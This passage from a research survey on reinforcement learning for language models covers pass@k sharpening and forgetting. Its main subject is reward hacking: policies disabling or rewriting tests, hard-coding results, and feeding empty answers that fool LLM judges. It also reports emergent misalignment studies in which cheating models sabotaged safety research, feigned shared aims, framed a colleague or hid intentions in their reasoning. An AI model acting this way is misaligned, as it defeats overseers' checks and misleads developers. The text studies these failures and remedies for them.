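| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical data, so the difference comes from the model. Mao and colleagues suggest that this checkpoint already had the skill but rarely used it, and that chance updates sometimes made it use the skill more. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

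These averages are far below the best runs because a typical random-reward run gained little and only lucky ones gained a great deal. That fits Wu and colleagues' report of unstable training, so the two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), for example, argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's answers are. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

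Outside teams should test on problems newer than the model and repeat the training on a second model family. The second check is easy to neglect because so many projects start from Qwen, including Tmax, SETA and DaisyRose. Terminal-Bench 4.1 is a better test than MATH-500 in one respect, since an agent has to complete a long task and cannot pass by recalling a short answer. But a model's score can still rise because the model has got used to the harness or is using a skill it already had, and comparing scores before and after training counts both as improvement.

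### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Even with a correct reward, training might only make a model more consistent at what it could already do. Researchers test this by giving it many attempts. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Training can sharpen a model, as researchers call it, raising its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) while lowering its chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100). Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 5%, and its average pass@100 is about 99%. If, after training, it solves one problem 90% of the time and the other never, its pass@1 rises to 45% but its pass@100 falls to 50%.

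Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in almost every comparison of models before and after RLVR. They tested Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and others on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The trained models' solutions were already fairly probable under the base models. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, whereas distillation from a stronger model did extend what a model could solve.

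With enough attempts, though, a model can guess a short answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes on GSM8K. The base and trained models had each solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of them, and the trained model had valid solutions to 23. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a model can't realistically pass a full set of tests by guessing.

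Defenders of reinforcement learning reply that these runs were too short or too narrow. The best-known example of this argument comes from ProRL, a recipe for long runs that periodically resets the KL penalty's reference model to the latest policy. Its developers hold that long, carefully controlled training can teach a model to solve problems its base model could not. The starting point also matters, since the small model in *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* showed sharpening only when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning.

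Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point to a weakness of GRPO, which cannot learn from hard problems when every rollout in the group fails. Their method samples 256 answers to each problem to find the limit of the policy's ability, picks 20 problems near that limit, and fine-tunes the policy on a stronger model's solutions to them. It then applies GRPO, and runs this whole cycle three times.

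A pipeline containing reinforcement learning raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This shows that such a pipeline can extend what a model solves. But the new solutions came from a teacher, so the result is as consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation as with the claim in the paper's title.

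Agents looked like a harder case for the sharpening theory, because base models have seen few examples of tool use. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, gave base models a simple prompt and a forgiving parser for their tool calls, then compared 14 of them with their released post-trained versions on three agent benchmarks. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 changed as follows over 128 attempts per task:

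| Tasks | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The base model overtook the post-trained one after about three attempts. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, the base model had still not overtaken the post-trained one after 128 attempts, so small models seem to lose less from post-training.

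The "tax" in the title compares how much each model gains from extra attempts. For a budget of K attempts, a model's score is

S(K) = average over k = 1 to K − 1 of (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1)

and the tax is the base model's score minus the post-trained model's. At 128 attempts it was positive in 36 of 42 cases. However, a positive tax does not mean that the base model solved more tasks. Suppose its success rates after one, two and three attempts are 25%, 40% and 50%, and the post-trained model's are 45%, 48% and 50%. Both end up solving half the tasks, but the scores are 0.23 and 0.06, for a tax of 0.17. The curves for individual models are better evidence. The comparison also covers everything developers did after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning, and Oh and colleagues switched off the post-trained models' long reasoning, so it does not isolate reinforcement learning.

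*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It reports that RLVR leaves a model's internal representations almost unchanged, so the model improves mostly on problems that its existing features already handle well. The model can learn to solve hard problems, but it forgets some easy ones in the process. In heavily trained domains, this forgetting hides the new successes, but on unfamiliar tasks the model forgets less and pass@k can rise.

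If sharpening is a side effect of rewarding single attempts, a different reward should reduce it. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, proved that optimizing pass@k with a KL penalty is equivalent to ordinary training with each reward multiplied by

k · (1 − p)^(k − 1)

where p is the success rate that the best policy would reach on that prompt. With k = 4, a success is worth 2.9 if p is 10% and only 0.004 if p is 90%, so training effort moves to the hard prompts. A team can estimate the multipliers once, before training, and keep its usual algorithm.

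The evidence favours the view that a short RLVR run mostly makes a model more reliable, and that new abilities require a teacher, a much longer run or an early starting point. Greater reliability is still useful to someone who asks an agent to fix a bug and wants the first attempt to work. A mathematician with an automatic proof checker might benefit more from thousands of varied attempts. The published gains for DaisyRose and SWE-2 are for single attempts, so they could reflect either greater reliability or new abilities.

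### What the model forgets

Training on a narrow set of tasks can damage skills that the tasks do not use. NVIDIA's PivotRL experiments on command-line tasks showed that reinforcement learning does less of this damage than supervised fine-tuning. Two studies from 2025 attribute the difference to whether the model generates the training text itself.

*RL's Razor* (2025) compares four training methods on science questions. Two used fresh answers from the model itself, and two used a fixed set of answers. In each pair, one method learned from both successes and failures, and the other from successes only. Learning from failures made no important difference. The methods that used fresh answers reached the same accuracy as the others with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model. That divergence, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot.

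*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion across several tasks and model families, and finds that neither the KL penalty nor the method of calculating advantages accounts for the difference. Dropping the penalty therefore looks less risky than one might expect. The paper also suggests a remedy for fine-tuning that takes less compute, because answers the model wrote at the start of each pass through the data may be recent enough.

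Models can still forget during further training, even on the training tasks themselves. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes policies that stop solving prompts they had mastered earlier in the same run, and proposes returning to those prompts when their success rate starts to fall. In Siri's run, doubling the number of steps from 200 to 400 improved mathematics a little more, while IFEval fell from 58% to 57%, a change too small to mean much by itself. Siri suggests merging the final weights with those of an earlier checkpoint to recover abilities lost during the mathematics training. Further training of any kind can also weaken a model's earlier safety training, even when the new data is harmless, though *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) identifies conditions under which RLVR leaves it intact.

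## How do models exploit these rewards, and what reduces it?

Every reward described so far is open to reward hacking, not just the preference models that Gao and colleagues studied. Replacing a preference model with a program changes which exploits work. A policy trained on test results gains nothing from flattery or a polished style, but it may gain a lot by tampering with the tests.

### Tests that a policy can tamper with

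To measure this kind of cheating, researchers need a task where a model can easily pass the tests without solving the problem, and where they can easily check the true result. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds one from an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy receives one file with the puzzle and another with the tests, and it can rewrite both. It earns the reward if the tests pass. A separate program checks the answer against the original puzzle, but its result doesn't affect the reward. A rollout that passes the tests but fails this check counts as cheating.

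The team trained eight open-weight models with GRPO. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, while the others got better at the puzzle. The team then repeated the reinforcement learning with those other models, but first fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The team had kept every solution that passed the tests, which is common practice, and about 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) were cheats. After this fine-tuning, several of the models learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but by the end it cheated on 96.3% of the puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B still did not learn to cheat.

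The examples seem to have taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a particular way to exploit the reward, as well as a tendency to do so. It almost always disabled the tests, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples, changed the puzzle into one it could solve.

Even a sound test can reward copying if the policy can find the answer. In software-repair tasks made from real projects, the project's version history may contain the developers' fix, which an agent can copy. Artificial tasks can also reveal the answer, as some in the original Tmax set did in their starting files.

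### Judges that accept empty answers

A policy can find answers that an LLM judge wrongly accepts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared the policy's answers with reference answers. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just a phrase announcing that a solution would follow, and the judge kept marking them correct.

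The team then tested judges on ten responses with no content, including a blank space, punctuation marks and stock opening phrases in several languages. The questions came from five datasets. A reliable judge would reject every response:

| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
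| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained to compare answers) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (Qwen2.5-7B, trained to compare answers) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B (the same, with the repair) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of this. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 0.88 for agreement with human graders, close to GPT-4o's 0.90.

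To repair the judge, the team had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 problems, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it wrong. They added these examples to the 160,000 used to train Multi-sub RM and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined set. None of the ten test responses appeared in the new examples. Most of the improvement over plain Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comes from the original 160,000 examples, but the new ones removed nearly all the remaining errors. Agreement with people barely changed, at 0.90 compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM. Because the repair targets answers that begin a solution and stop, phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result, might still fool the judge.

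Simpler remedies gave mixed results. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average rate of accepting empty responses to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the judge cut the larger model's rate on grade-school mathematics from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, the larger model still accepted 50.1% of the empty responses, and judges often need to see such questions to make sense of the answers.

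A flaw in a judge does no harm until the policy produces an answer that triggers it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict which flaw a policy will exploit first by multiplying how often it produces each kind of empty answer by how often the judge accepts that kind. Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. If 2% of them are of one kind and the judge accepts 60% of those, the policy collects about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. Another kind that makes up 1% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time earns about 2.3, so the policy should exploit the more common kind first.

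The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against seven judges. In the 12 main runs where the policy learned to exploit its judge, the product identified the first flaw every time, while the judge's acceptance rate alone did so only 6 times. However, the team had planted the empty answers in the policy's fine-tuning data. Without this, the policy wrote such answers only 19 times in 174,760 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge in the control runs.

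All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, and GRPO's formula explains why. An empty answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one accepted in a group of eight, but only +0.38 if the judge also accepts six others. Developers who filter out easy prompts to get a stronger training signal may therefore also make cheating more rewarding.

Judges that grade against rubrics make subtler mistakes. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 25 steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited. All three rejected 39% of these credits at first and 65% by the end. The judge's most common error was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. Rubrics also encourage length, and the answers in this study became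 less concise.

### Preference models and style

The evidence for preference models is less direct. DeepSeek kept R1's preference stage short because longer training led to reward hacking, and NVIDIA observed more reward hacking as its policies grew, but neither measured how much of it came from style.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model. Its win rate rose from 37.1% to 53.6% on Arena-Hard, but only from 35.6% to 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, whose scoring corrects for length. Its score on MT-Bench, another chat test, fell from 8.7 to 8.4. A policy that had learned a longer or showier style might produce this pattern. However, training on their own rule-based reward also raised the win rate far more on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval 2 (by 18.7 and 5.8 points), so differences between the tests may partly explain the gap.

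Flattery is a known problem with LLM judges too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the exploits in rubric training, and describes a testbed that plants known biases in a judge to study how they lead to hacking. Moonshot's rule against opening with praise for the question suggests that the company ran into flattery while training K2.

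### Does learned cheating spread?

Learning to cheat on one kind of task can lead models to cheat on others. Khalifa and colleagues took models trained on the arithmetic puzzle and tested them on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with some of the tests visible. They used GPT-5-nano to identify solutions that hard-coded the expected results. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated this way rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models had learned to disable tests during training, so hard-coding the results was a new way to cheat.

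A more serious possibility is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and two open-weight Qwen3 models on about a thousand examples of gaming a grader in harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a short function. The models then gamed unfamiliar tasks, and some, most clearly GPT-4.1, also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

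In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning on its closed Claude models. Its researchers told a model about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, then trained it in Anthropic coding environments where those tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developer's aims.

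Attempts to reproduce this on open-weight models have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained four Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three loopholes. They described the loopholes in the prompt and told the models not to use them, but all four learned to use them in most runs. Even in the most affected of these runs, misbehaviour averaged only 4.0% to 6.4% over six tests. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that had learned of the loopholes from documents reached 12.8%, mostly because it framed a colleague for misconduct 65% of the time in one test.

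In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so honest solutions failed, and the prompt hinted at the loopholes. In all five measured runs where the model learned to cheat, it scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined misalignment scale, clearly higher than models that had not learned to cheat.

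Elsewhere, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat on a more varied set of programming tasks without any hints, but showed almost no wider misbehaviour. There is therefore stronger evidence that learning to cheat leads to other cheating than that it leads to misconduct in general. Telling a model about a cheat in advance may affect whether it develops wider misbehaviour, especially if the model already associates cheating with bad character.

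### Repairing the environment and the data

The most direct remedy is to remove the opportunity to cheat. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, before an agent starts a software task, NVIDIA permanently deletes all project history from after the task's starting point, so that no command can recover the real fix. A filter also blocks commands that would fetch the history again or download anything from GitHub. These measures take little compute, but the filter prevents legitimate downloads too. An agent could still remember the fix from pretraining or find it on another site, and the measures don't address weak tests. NVIDIA does not report how often agents had copied fixes, so how much the measures help is unknown.

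NVIDIA also discarded fine-tuning examples in which an agent had used commands of this kind. Khalifa and colleagues' results support this. When they removed every cheat from the fine-tuning examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any remedy they tried. This filtering requires the developer to check each example against the true goal, but only once. Clean data would not have stopped the two models that learned to cheat without examples.

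Khalifa and colleagues also tried penalizing cheating during training. In their puzzle, cheating requires a forbidden edit to a file, so a program can detect it by comparing the files before and after. A cheat then earned 1 − p instead of 1, where p is the penalty. With p between 0.25 and 0.75, cheating fell below 20% while honest success kept improving. On HumanEval, the largest penalty cut the share of cheats from 38% to 15%. Even with that penalty, a cheat earned 0.25, more than the zero earned by an honest failure. A detector also misses any trick that its designers did not foresee, and training against cheating can lead a model to hide it. Khalifa and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which a model learned to hide its intentions in its reasoning while it continued to cheat.

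### Changing the training prompt

Telling the model not to tamper with the tests worked badly in the same experiments. Cheating fell, but the honest success rate settled near 40% with a mild instruction and dropped to zero with a stricter one.

With inoculation prompting, the developer instead tells the model during training that exploiting the loophole is acceptable or even desired, then removes this instruction afterwards. The idea is that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to see itself as a rule-breaker. In the puzzle experiments, cheating nearly disappeared once the instruction was removed, but honest success fell early in training and only partly recovered.

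Anthropic found inoculation prompting the most reliable of its remedies for preventing wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny found that inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit in Olmo 7B, whose misbehaviour on two tests was highest with inoculation prompts. The method can also speed up cheating during training, which takes up rollouts that could have taught the model to solve the task. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment until a particular context triggers it, so tests with ordinary prompts may miss it.

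Jose and Stastny also tried inoculating a model in advance, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, worse than models without the documents. A model's stated beliefs are apparently a poor predictor of how later training will change it.

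### Stronger judges, outside checks and early stopping

A stronger judge reduces errors but costs more to run. When the Scale AI researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, the share of new medical credits that all three outside models rejected stayed between 15% and 21%. The policy's HealthBench score kept rising and reached 0.316. With the weaker judge, it peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as often.

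Stopping at step 200 would have kept the best result from training with the weaker judge, but the training reward didn't show this peak because it kept rising to the end. Judges not used in training can reveal the peak. The researchers used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which required three calls to expensive models for every criterion at each checkpoint. Like a stronger training judge, these judges would still miss anything the rubric leaves out.

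The researchers found a signal in the policy itself that requires no other model. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had the policy write ten answers to each question, and compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns what the rubric rewards. In all four runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the point where the outside judges' scores peaked. However, this method can't identify which criteria the policy is exploiting.

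Mixing rewards makes it harder for a policy to exploit one scorer's mistakes. NVIDIA added preference-based training to the checks for Ultra's instruction-following and factuality specialist to prevent it from collapsing or overfitting to its environments, but doesn't report a comparison run without the mixture. Each extra scorer requires more compute and can make training noisier, as it did for Tülu 3. Mixing also does little to stop a policy from exploiting mistakes the scorers share.

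Developers can use Lyu and colleagues' method to look for flaws in a reward before training. It took 4,000 sampled answers, about 5% as many as one of their training runs, but it predicts only the first flaw that a policy will exploit. When they blocked one flaw in each of four runs, the policy found another every time.
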